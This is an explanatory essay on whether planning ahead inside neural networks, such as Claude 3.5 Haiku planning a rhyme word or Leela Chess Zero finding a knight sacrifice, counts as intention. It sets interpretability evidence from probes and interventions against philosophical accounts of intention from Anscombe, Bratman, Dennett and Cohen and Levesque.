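# Is planning ahead inside a neural network enough to call it intention?

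## What it means for a network to plan ahead, and what intention might add

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Some networks plan ahead, meaning that they compute something about their later outputs before they produce the current one. A language model can represent a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in it, and a chess network can work out a later move before it picks the next one. When people plan something, such as a trip, they usually intend to do it. Whether planning is also a sign of intention in a network depends partly on what happens inside the network and partly on what "intention" means.

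### From input to output

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and produces one new token. It generates text by adding that token to the sequence and running again. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes the two parts of the transformer, the usual design for language models. Multi-layer perceptrons process information within one token position, and attention moves information between positions. The parts are stacked in layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. One run from input to output is a forward pass, which ends with a probability for every token that might come next.

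This procedure does not require the model to work out the end of a sentence before writing the beginning. But attention lets later positions use what the layers computed at earlier ones, so a result that does not help predict the next word can still affect a later word.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search procedure that tries out possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search. This network takes in one board position and gives a probability for every legal move. It is also a transformer, with 15 layers and the board's 64 squares in place of tokens. It doesn't write out reasoning or try out moves, so any computation about later moves has to happen within those 15 layers. After the opponent replies, the network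 receives the new position as a separate input and starts the computation over.

### Reading a network and changing it

Activations are numbers, and researchers have to work out what they represent. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or the capital of a state. Lindsey and colleagues report that single neurons typically do several unrelated jobs, so they trained a substitute component that imitates the model's activity with units that are mostly inactive. They label each unit by looking at the texts on which it is most active, which takes judgement, and they concede that the notion of a feature remains fuzzy. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features caused other features and the output on a single input. Because the graph describes the substitute directly and the model only indirectly,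 they treat it as a source of hypotheses. They say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information out of activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and trained a probe to predict the word on which the model would end the second line. In the most important test, the probe had access only to the activations at the line break. Accurate predictions show that the information is present there, but not that the network uses it. Attention may have carried the sound of "fright" forward to the line break without any later step using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe an imaginary model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many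 of its outputs, even though printing them requires no planning.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. They can switch a feature off, steer by adding a direction to the activations, or patch by copying in activations from another run. To patch a couplet, they run the model once on the "fright" line and once on a line with a different rhyme, then copy the activations at one spot from the second run into the first. If the model now finishes the "fright" couplet with the other rhyme, later steps must be using what is stored at that spot.

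Ma and Rui applied both methods to three families of open models. The probe found the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but patching the line break changed the rhyme in only one of all the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. The others drew on the rhyme word itself throughout, although the line break held the same information. A claim that a network plans therefore needs evidence from an intervention. Even a successful intervention can show that a network uses a representation without showing whether the representation serves as a forecast or as a goal.

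### Lookahead, forward planning and backward planning

Lookahead means computing something about one's own later outputs or actions before choosing the present one. Researchers who study language models divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an internal representation at an early position that causes a particular later output. The target is the future word, move or state that this representation stands for. In backward planning, the model uses the representation to choose the intermediate steps so that the later output fits.

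Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its representation of a target word meets two causal conditions. If the input is *n* tokens long, the representation must cause the target to appear at some position *n + k*, with *k* greater than 1. It must also cause the model to write a context that makes room for the target. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This is forward planning alone, because "is" would very likely have come next whatever the capital was. In a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", and the right choice depends on that later noun. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an" and then "accountant",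 both conditions hold, with one word between the input and the target.

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes explicit plans, which the model writes out as part of its output, from implicit plans, which exist only in its activations. The verse and chess plans are implicit, so finding them takes probes and interventions.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to produce such a line, improvisation and planning. An improviser writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line, when the sentence may no longer allow one, while a planner picks the rhyme first. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break,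 before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line. The early representation of "rabbit" led the model to end the line with that word, which is forward planning. It also favoured the word "like" in the middle of the line, since a comparison is an easy way to bring in an animal, and this is backward planning.

In the chess puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn will capture it. The capture is Black's only reply, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a player who finds it by lookahead has to work out the rook move while choosing the knight move. The rook move is the target, and using it to choose the knight move is backward planning. Alternatively, the network may have learned a heuristic, a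 rule of thumb about which moves tend to win in similar-looking positions, and may pick the knight move without representing the checkmate at all. The chess case also differs from the couplet in a way that matters for intention. The "rabbit" features remain available to attention while the model writes the line, whereas the chess network receives the position after the capture as a new input and has to find the rook move again.

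### What people mean by intending

Philosophers usually begin with three ways we talk about intention. A person can intend to finish a book review by Friday, can open a laptop with the intention of writing it, and can type the first sentence intentionally. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), where much of the modern discussion starts, introduced the subject through these three uses. She thought it implausible that the word had three separate meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of the field is to find what unites the uses.

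In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how ordinary speakers distinguish intending from wanting and proposed three criteria. People can intend only their own actions, but they can want anything, including world peace. Intentions usually result from reasoning, while desires are inputs to it. An intention also carries a commitment to act, which a desire need not. For example, someone may want to scream at the boss but have decided against it. People's choice of verbs closely follows the first criterion. When Malle and Knobe asked students to fill the gap in "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 94 per cent chose a verb of desire such as "want". When they removed the word "you", so that the sentence was about the speaker's own return, 82 per cent chose "intend", "plan" or "decide".

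Intending is harder to separate from predicting, because the same sentence can express either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) discusses the remark "I am going to fail this exam". A student who means it as a prediction will defend it with evidence, for instance that she has failed every other exam in the course. A student who intends to fail will give a reason for failing, perhaps that she wants to annoy her parents. Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. The shopper's list corresponds to a directive state, whose function is to bring its content about, and the detective's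 to a state whose function is to describe. The two states often occur together, and many philosophers hold that anyone who intends to do something also believes that it will happen.

A thing can have a function without having a mind. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart intends nothing. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there, one of several analyses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). By that standard a "rabbit" feature may well have a function, if training kept it because it helped the model to continue verse. Goal-directed behaviour does not require much either. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and his colleagues defined it as behaviour controlled by feedback, which includes an animal's regulation of its own temperature.

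People don't observe these distinctions strictly in ordinary speech. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) notes that people will happily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, observes that people describe a toaster by what it is for, but say that the Go program AlphaGo wanted to win, although nothing in its structure need correspond to a want. Such talk helps an opponent guess the program's next move, but it is weak evidence about what the program contains.

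The distinction between intending to do something later and acting intentionally also runs through the whole debate. A person can intend to do something without having done anything about it yet, such as reviewing a book by Friday when the book is still unopened. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls this future-directed intention and contrasts it with the present-directed intention of someone who means to start the car now. Acting intentionally requires an actual deed. Anscombe's test for it is whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a man who moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumps because he is refilling the house supply. A person can wave to a friend intentionally with no earlier plan. Bratman argues that a person can even hit a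 target intentionally without having intended to hit it, as when a player aims at two targets at once, knowing that the game allows only one hit.

### The question

Suppose interventions have shown that a network plans ahead, meaning that it represents a future target and that this representation steers its present outputs toward the target. Does intention require anything more?

"Why?" can ask for a cause or a reason. Someone who asks why the lights went out wants a cause. An attribution graph shows the causes of Claude's word choices. These choices can be described like the actions of the man at the pump, in that Claude wrote "like" to lead up to "rabbit", and "rabbit" to complete the rhyme. People dispute whether the graph also shows a reason, and whether that reason is the model's own.

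People disagree on four points about whether such planning amounts to intention. The first is whether a language model's representation of "rabbit" is a forecast of the coming word or an aim to write it, since the model learns by predicting text. The second is whether the plan determines the act or accompanies a choice that other parts of the network would have made anyway. The third is how long a plan must last. Someone who intends to go to the bakery is settled on going, plans the rest of the day on that assumption and does not reconsider without a new reason; philosophers call this commitment. The fourth is whose aim it is. The user asked for the couplet and the training process rewarded winning chess, so the aim may belong to the user or the training process more than to the network.

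On one view, planning ahead is enough for intention, because intending, in a machine or a person, is just representing a target and steering toward it. The opposing view, which draws on Bratman, holds that intending also requires commitment, so a network that plans without commitment has aims but no intentions. Others think the question has no yes-or-no answer, because intention comes in degrees and kinds, and a network may have some features of human intention but lack others.

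## The view that representing a target and steering toward it is enough

On this view, nothing separates planning from intending. The argument is that a mental state counts as a belief, a desire or an intention because of the job it does, and the job of an intention is to represent an outcome and select means to it. Some networks contain a state that does this job, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's early representation of "rabbit", so those networks intend. Someone who accepts the premises can't then ask whether the network really intends, any more than they can ask whether a device that reliably catches mice is really a mousetrap.

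Different writers defend different premises, and those who come closest to the conclusion mostly get there by another route.

### A state is what it does

The premise about jobs is the core of functionalism, a long-standing position in the philosophy of mind. Functionalism can be applied to machines because neurons and numbers could in principle do the same job. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a version they call representationalism, which they associate with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this version, a system believes something if one of its internal states represents that thing and plays the right causal role in the system. Attah (2025), cited in Millière and Buckner's (2026) survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, applies functionalism directly to intention, arguing that the design of language models can support communicative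 intentions, the intentions people have when they say something.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) takes its account of what an intention does from the belief-desire-intention model. In this model, an agent has beliefs about the state of the world and desires that rank possible future states. From these it forms intentions about how to reach a state it desires, and the intentions produce its actions. Andreas credits the model to Bratman, although Bratman thinks that an intention also involves commitment. The paper's standards for beliefs and desires are undemanding. A belief is roughly any part of the system's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the system has observed. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the system does.

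The remaining premise, that some networks have such states, is a matter for experiment. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that this representation then shapes what the model writes next, much as a speaker's state of mind shapes an utterance. Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia that had three kinds of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of the encyclopedia's documents without labelling their authors. A probe identified the kind of author from the model's activations with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average internal state for the first kind of author, 89 per cent of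 its documents kept to that author's beliefs.

Real text gives similar results. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted reviewers' ratings with 92 per cent accuracy, though the network's training data did not include the ratings. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value.

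Both experiments include interventions, so they show that the network uses the representation, but they give weaker support to the claim about selecting means. The review unit sets the tone of the words that come next. It doesn't lead the network to choose an earlier word so that a later one will fit. The couplet and the chess puzzle are better cases, because the target lies ahead and the steps before it depend on it. But the people who report such results do not usually speak of intention. Lindsey and colleagues describe what they found in the couplet as planning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite that finding as evidence that a model's internal representations cause its behaviour, but they turn to other evidence when they ask whether language models have intentions.

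### Goldstein and Levinstein's case, and their doubts about it

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have a folk psychology, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions by which people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour. They divide this into whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act. In an earlier version of their paper (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024), they said outright that a model with both would have a folk psychology. The published version omits that sentence but keeps the more cautious remark that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two.

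They are confident that language models have representations. They collect five conditions from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet each one. A representation should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from a process of selection such as evolution or training. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A probe could identify from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board.

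This is good evidence that the network represents the board as it stands, but an intention is about something that has not happened yet. Millière and Buckner point out that nobody has shown Othello-GPT playing out future moves to find a way to win. Besides the rhyming result, Goldstein and Levinstein cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences produced by a hidden random process and found that their activations held information about possible futures beyond the next token. But a forecast also contains information about the future, so this result does not show that the network is steering toward any of those futures.

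The case for dispositions to act is less secure. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a program that only produces text can still act, because people do a great deal in text, and a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 made higher offers as proposer if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it asked for a smaller share as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take these results as evidence that the models can use game theory. The results could also be a simpler effect of earlier text on later text, since a conversation that has just described the responder's position may make generous offers more likely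 without any plan to win acceptance.

Coding agents are a stronger example. These are language models with access to tools such as code editors. They break a large task into smaller ones, run tests and try again when something fails, and they often write out a list of steps and follow it. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes something about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to carry out its current plan. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour comes from several sources (pretraining, later training and the user's instructions) with no clear hierarchy of goals.

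Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess in one has no interest in the poetry written in another. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Either answer could be true, but both would need independent support, because almost any behaviour can be explained by positing another agent or another lie. Goldstein and Levinstein call for experiments on whether a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt, and they say the existing data "is not decisive".

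People who hold this view think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network and don't have to rely on its behaviour. This is the main reason a functionalist should care about planning experiments.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to attribute intentions to a system without looking inside it. Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program if they knew it. In practice, they would assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and work out which move would serve it best. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. In *Philosophy Now*, he extends it even to a thermostat, which "wants" to maintain a temperature and updates its "belief" about the current one. He calls anything that the strategy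 predicts successfully, and more efficiently than the alternatives, an intentional system. *The Intentional Stance*, Lancaster University's notes on Dennett, stresses that the test is pragmatic. Good chess computers pass it, whether or not they "really" have plans and desires.

In *True Believers*, Dennett combines two views of belief. On the realist view, whether someone has a belief is an objective fact about their insides, like whether they have a virus. On the interpretationist view, it is more like whether someone has style or talent. Dennett thought that the patterns in behavior were objective but could be seen only by adopting the intentional stance, so he did not regard intentions as merely a convenient fiction.

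If Dennett is right, a chess network may well have intentions, but not because it looks ahead. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that interpretationists do not treat the presence of a particular kind of internal state as directly relevant. Suppose researchers found that Leela had chosen the knight sacrifice by a rule of thumb, without representing the checkmate. An opponent would still do best to assume that Leela was trying to win, so Leela would still count as an intentional system. Lookahead could matter indirectly, because a network that works out consequences will probably keep playing sensibly in strange positions where rules of thumb fail, and others will still be able to predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. The evidence for intention would still be the good play, and an attribution graph would at most help to explain that play.

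Other defenders of machine intentions also don't appeal to planning. Cappelen and Dever (2025), as described by Millière and Buckner, start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering involves beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answered is also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. If the argument succeeds, it applies even to a model that never plans past the next word. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written with AI safety in mind, draws a more modest lesson from Dennett. It recommends that people stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given what they know.

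### Precedents for a thin sense of "intention"

The functional argument has better support from two fields that have used "intended" and "intention" in a thin sense for decades.

In classical AI, a planner is a program that assembles a sequence of steps to reach a goal. Each step has effects, and preconditions that must hold before it can happen. Young and Moore (1994), in *DPOCL*, described a planner for explanations, where the steps are utterances and the effects are changes in what the listener believes. They needed to separate intended effects from side effects so that, when a listener missed something, the program would try again only if conveying it was intended.

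Their definition works backwards from the goal. The planner draws a causal link wherever an effect of one step supplies something a later step needs. An effect counts as intended if it establishes one of the plan's goals, or if it supplies a precondition for another step that itself has an intended effect. A further clause extends this to plans nested inside larger plans. Everything else a step brings about is a side effect. In one of their examples, the program generates text saying that Lucentio has asked for Bianca's hand and that he always considered her Baptista's fairest daughter. The hearer's belief about Lucentio's opinion is intended because it supports the news of the proposal. The hearer also learns that Baptista has other daughters, which would be a side effect if nothing in the plan depends on it.

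The definition also applies to networks. When an intervention shows that the word "like" helped to make room for "rabbit", it establishes something close to a causal link, and the definition would count making room for an animal as an intended effect of writing "like". Any rhythm the word gave the line would be a side effect. But the definition only sorts the effects of steps in a plan whose goals are already fixed. It doesn't explain what it takes for a program to have a goal of its own. Young and Moore's program also did more with its intended effects than the argument requires, since it kept a record of them so that it could respond when one failed.

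Neuroscientists apply the word "intention" to brain cells. The posterior parietal cortex lies between the brain's visual and motor areas, and some of its neurons stay active while a monkey waits to move toward a place it has seen. Snyder, Batista and Andersen (1997), in *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex*, designed an experiment to test whether this activity reflects attention to the place or a plan to move there. Batista's thesis (1999) reprints the study and gives the details. Two macaques sat in front of an array of buttons. A light flashed briefly on one button, red if the monkey was to look at it and green if the monkey was to reach for it. The monkey then had to wait at least a second before moving in complete darkness.

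If the cells only tracked attention, they should have responded the same way whichever movement was coming. During the wait, 373 of 652 neurons responded to the direction of the planned movement, and 68 per cent of these did so for only one kind of movement (47 per cent for reaches and 21 per cent for eye movements). The researchers suspected that some of the rest were responding to a movement that the monkey had planned out of habit and would not make. So they flashed red and green together on opposite sides, which required the monkey to look one way while reaching the other. Including the cells that this test revealed raised the proportion specific to one movement to 84 per cent. They concluded that the area carries signals about "what the animal intends to do".

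The experiment recorded activity without altering it, so it is more like probing a neural network than intervening on one. Snyder, Batista and Andersen (2000) give causal evidence in *Intention-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex*. They report that stimulating one part of this cortex produces eye movements and that temporarily inactivating it impairs them. They add that it was not yet known how elaborate a plan the area encodes. The contrast with attention was also still in dispute in 2015, when Connolly, Kentridge and Cavina-Pratesi, in *Coding of attention across the human intraparietal sulcus*, described a four-decade debate over intention and attention in the parietal cortex.

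It matters for the functional argument that the researchers used "intention" and "plan" almost interchangeably and required only that the signal specify a coming movement. They even counted cells that tracked habitual, unexecuted plans as reflecting the animal's intent, although a monkey that automatically plans one movement and then makes another hardly seems settled on the first. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because nobody in this dispute was asking whether monkeys have intentions. The researchers took an animal that most people already credit with intentions and looked for the neurons involved. Even if a signal is part of how a monkey intends, a similar signal would not necessarily be an intention in a system that may not have intentions at all.

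### The satnav objection

The most obvious problem with the view is that it implies too many things have intentions. A car's satnav represents a destination and selects turns that lead there. Changing the destination changes the turns, which is the same sort of evidence researchers have for the "rabbit" features. By Young and Moore's definition, reaching the motorway junction is an intended effect of the first turn, because the rest of the route depends on getting there, and passing the cathedral is a side effect. A hand-written chess engine looks ahead more explicitly than Leela's policy network, since a programmer wrote it to try out moves and replies one after another. Few people would say that the satnav or the engine intends anything, so if the premises imply that they do, one of the premises is probably wrong.

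A defender can accept the result. Andreas more or less does, saying that when language models simulate goal-directed behaviour, they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as a task-and-motion planner, the software that works out a robot's movements. Dennett is similarly willing to attribute beliefs and goals to a thermostat. The position is consistent, but on this view "the network intends to write *rabbit*" would add nothing to "the network plans ahead to *rabbit*". Someone who wanted to know whether a model intended to mislead them would learn little from hearing that it did, if it intended this only in the sense that a satnav intends to get them to their destination.

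Most people who find the view attractive will want to keep the satnav out, and there are several ways to try.

One reply is that the network learned its target-directed states, whereas a programmer wrote the satnav's. This has some theoretical support, since training can give a state a function and many philosophers, as Millière and Buckner explain, ground the content of a representation in its function. A state with a function can also go wrong, as when a network represents a singular noun as plural and then picks the wrong verb. But Millière and Buckner add that designers' intentions may assign functions to the states of some artificial systems, so the satnav's destination can have a function too. Learning is also too common to be what makes a state an intention. The network that read Amazon reviews learned its sentiment unit, but it would be strange to say that it intended to praise a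 pair of trousers. The reply also creates a problem for functionalists. Suppose a network learned to do exactly what the satnav does, step for step. If the network intends and the satnav doesn't, then intention requires the right history as well as lookahead, which contradicts the argument's opening premise that only what a state does matters.

Flexibility looks like a more promising way to exclude the satnav, but it can mean two things. One is having many possible targets. A language model can aim at a rhyme, a noun or a working program, while a satnav only finds routes. This standard excludes the satnav, but it also threatens to exclude Leela, which only plays chess. The other is pursuing the same target by different means as circumstances change, which is what Goldstein and Levinstein look for in an agent. The satnav does this better than many networks. It finds a new route whenever the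 driver misses a turn, whereas a language model's behaviour shifts with the wording of a prompt. Either way, the defender has added a condition that lookahead doesn't supply.

The best reply is that intention also depends on how the target connects with the rest of the system. When a person intends to drive to a museum, the intention affects more than her route. She checks that she has petrol, turns down an invitation for the afternoon, and drops the plan if she learns that the museum is shut. The satnav's destination affects little besides its directions, and it will guide her to the museum even if it is shut. Because this is a difference in what the states do, a functionalist can appeal to it and still hold that mental states are defined by what they do.

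But this reply changes the premise about what an intention does. An intention must now represent an outcome, guide the selection of means to it, and also be available to the system's other reasoning, so here too lookahead alone is not enough. Butlin (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner summarise, draws a similar line for desire. A system can be an agent if it learns to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal, but to have desires it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Butlin finds that most language-model agents fall short, because designers specify the agents' goals.

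The change also requires better evidence for networks. Suppressing the "rabbit" features shows that they affect the line in which the word appears, but not that anything else in the model takes the coming rabbit into account, as the driver's other plans take account of the museum. The same goes for the rook move that Leela works out while choosing the knight move. Perhaps such connections exist in larger models or in agents that work on a task for hours. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are more sympathetic to machine minds than most, say it is not clear that language models' representations play the right kind of role in behaviour to count as beliefs or desires.

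## The view that planning without commitment is not intention

A driver who intends to go to the museum turns down an invitation for that afternoon, while her satnav only gives directions. Bratman based his theory of intention on differences like this one. On his theory, to intend something is to be committed to it, and the commitment consists in how the intention affects a person's thinking after the decision. If he is right, a state that only represents a target and steers toward it is not an intention. Bratman wrote about people, so applying his theory to neural networks is a further step.

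### What commitment involves

Bratman argued against philosophers who thought that an intention was just a combination of desires and beliefs. He objected that people can settle a question that their desires and beliefs leave open. Suppose two bakeries are equally close and sell equally good bread. Someone who picks the one by the station doesn't want its bread any more than before, but from then on she plans to walk that way, and she may arrange to meet a friend there. Bratman concluded that an intention is a state of mind distinct from desires and beliefs.

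In his 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman gave two reasons for deciding early, which Makowski (2016) summarises in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*. People have limited time to deliberate, so they can't think everything through at the moment of acting. Early decisions also help people coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. As Bridewell points out, someone who intends to buy bread today can already plan on having a sandwich tomorrow.

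An intention settles whether to act, but it also raises new questions. Plans are usually partial, as Bratman explains in *Faces of Intention* (1999), and people have to fill them in over time. Someone who has decided to visit Japan next month now has to find a flight and a hotel. Her intention also rules out options that would clash with the trip, such as a conference in Berlin that week. And it is stable, so she doesn't ask herself every morning whether to go.

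Two demands of rationality go with these roles, and one is consistency. Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent if they could all fit into one plan that could succeed while her beliefs were true. Desires don't have to meet this standard. Someone who knows there isn't time for both can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today, but it is irrational to intend both.

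The other demand, means-end coherence, requires someone who intends an end to intend the necessary steps. Philosophers have since limited this to the steps that the person believes won't happen unless she intends them. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) illustrates this with an example from John Broome. A traveller who has to wake at six to catch a flight doesn't need to intend to wake at six if the neighbour's donkey wakes her then every morning.

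People can violate these demands and still have intentions, so inconsistency alone would not show that a network lacks them. But Bratman also makes the psychological claim that people who notice a conflict between their intentions generally try to remove it. Researchers could look for that tendency in a network.

Bratman uses the same roles to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. A marathon runner may know that the race will wear down her shoes, but she doesn't look for ways to do so or adjust her running to make sure it happens. But if she intends to reach the track by nine, she works out how to get there and finds her way by what she sees. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like the intention than the foresight, because they also promoted the word "like", a means to the rhyme. Someone who thinks intention requires commitment can accept this and still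 object that choosing a means is only one of the roles.

Resisting reconsideration is easy to confuse with simply lasting. In 1987 Bratman used "stability" and "inertia" interchangeably and said that this property comes in degrees. One person reopens a question if things turn out slightly differently from what she expected, and another only after something like an earthquake. Makowski argues that the two differ because inertia is passive, while stability also involves being ready to reconsider for a good reason.

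In a language model, a representation of "rabbit" at the line break will still be there at the end of the line whatever happens in between, which is inertia rather than stability. To show stability, researchers would have to find that later computation kept relying on the representation when it could have used another, and stopped relying on it if the rest of the line made "rabbit" absurd.

### Cohen and Levesque's definition

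Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, made the idea precise enough to use in designing artificial agents. They treat an intention as a choice plus a commitment to it, and specify the commitment by stating when the agent can drop the goal.

They begin with a persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p*, where *p* is some state of affairs, if three things are true. The agent has the goal that *p* will be true later. It believes that *p* is not true now. And it will not give up the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. In symbols:

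P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) )

BEL means "believes", and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true, and BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever happens, A must happen first. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done that action while believing that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes actions the agent performs by accident.

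Suppose Mina has the goal of posting a letter, which she knows is still in her bag. If she posts it at noon and stops thinking about it, she has dropped the goal because she believes she has achieved it. If the letter falls into a river and dissolves, she can drop the goal because she believes she will never post it. But if she sees a café, loses interest and forgets the letter while it is still in her bag, the last clause is false, and she never had a persistent goal of posting it, however keen she was that morning.

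A goal's persistence depends on what would make the agent give it up, so the goal's effect on behaviour at one moment can't show whether it is persistent. Researchers could test a network for persistence by changing the circumstances partway through a task and observing which changes make it abandon its target. Suppose one surprising word in the middle of the line led Claude to switch from "rabbit" to "habit", although it could still have ended the line with "rabbit". Claude would then have had no persistent goal of writing "rabbit", though it might have had one of writing a rhyme. Researchers would also need to establish that the model believed a target was out of reach, which is harder than finding the target.

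The definition is too strict for people, who cancel trips for good reasons without believing the trips have become impossible. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow an intention to depend on a background belief or another goal, and the agent may also give up the intention when that belief or goal changes. Mina could drop her goal if she learned that the recipient no longer needs the letter.

The definition is also too weak in one respect. A satnav without a cancel button would come close to having a persistent goal, if it has beliefs at all, but it would be odd to say that removing the button had made it more committed. Bratman's other roles exclude the satnav because its destination does not shape any other plans. Bridewell makes a related point about AI systems with built-in definitions of belief, desire and intention. Such a definition can capture some features of intention but omit others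 that people use to predict each other, such as how someone's plans affect which objects and events matter to them.

### The player with two targets

Bratman uses a series of video games to argue that a person can aim at something without intending it. In the first, a player guides a missile toward a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. Bratman says he hits it intentionally. He may also intend to hit it, despite his doubt, since people can intend things they aren't confident of doing. For example, Bratman might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once he is on his bike, he may well forget.

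Next, the player plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1, again intentionally, and misses target 2. On what Bratman calls the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it, so the player intended to hit target 1. He tried equally hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that one too. This is not a problem for the Simple View, because he could have hit both.

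Finally, Bratman links the machines so that they shut down if the player is about to hit both targets at once, and the player knows this. Hitting either target earns a reward. Each is hard to hit, so he reasonably decides that trying for both is worth the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1, again by skill and in the way he was trying to.

On the Simple View, the player intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would be inconsistent and he would be irrational. Bratman sees nothing irrational in what the player did. He concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, although he aimed at each and hit one intentionally.

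The player does intend something. Bratman suggests that he may intend to try for each target, to hit each if he can, or to hit one of the two. These intentions differ from an intention to hit target 1 in how they affect his other intentions. If he intended to hit target 1, he would have to treat hitting target 2 as ruled out, and he doesn't.

This limits what the case can show about networks. It shows that an agent with intentions can also have aims that are not intentions, but not that something can have aims without having any intentions. Bratman holds that acting intentionally generally involves intending something, though he allows one possible exception. Someone who reaches up to catch a ball that a friend has thrown without warning catches it intentionally, but perhaps without any intention. A network with aims but no intentions would be more like this person than like the player.

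### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active together at the line break, but the line can end with only one of them. If each representation were an intention, Claude would have two intentions that could not both succeed. Following Bratman, one could say instead that Claude aims at each word but intends neither. As with the player, this may be a sensible strategy, because a model with two rhymes available is more likely to find a line that ends with one of them.

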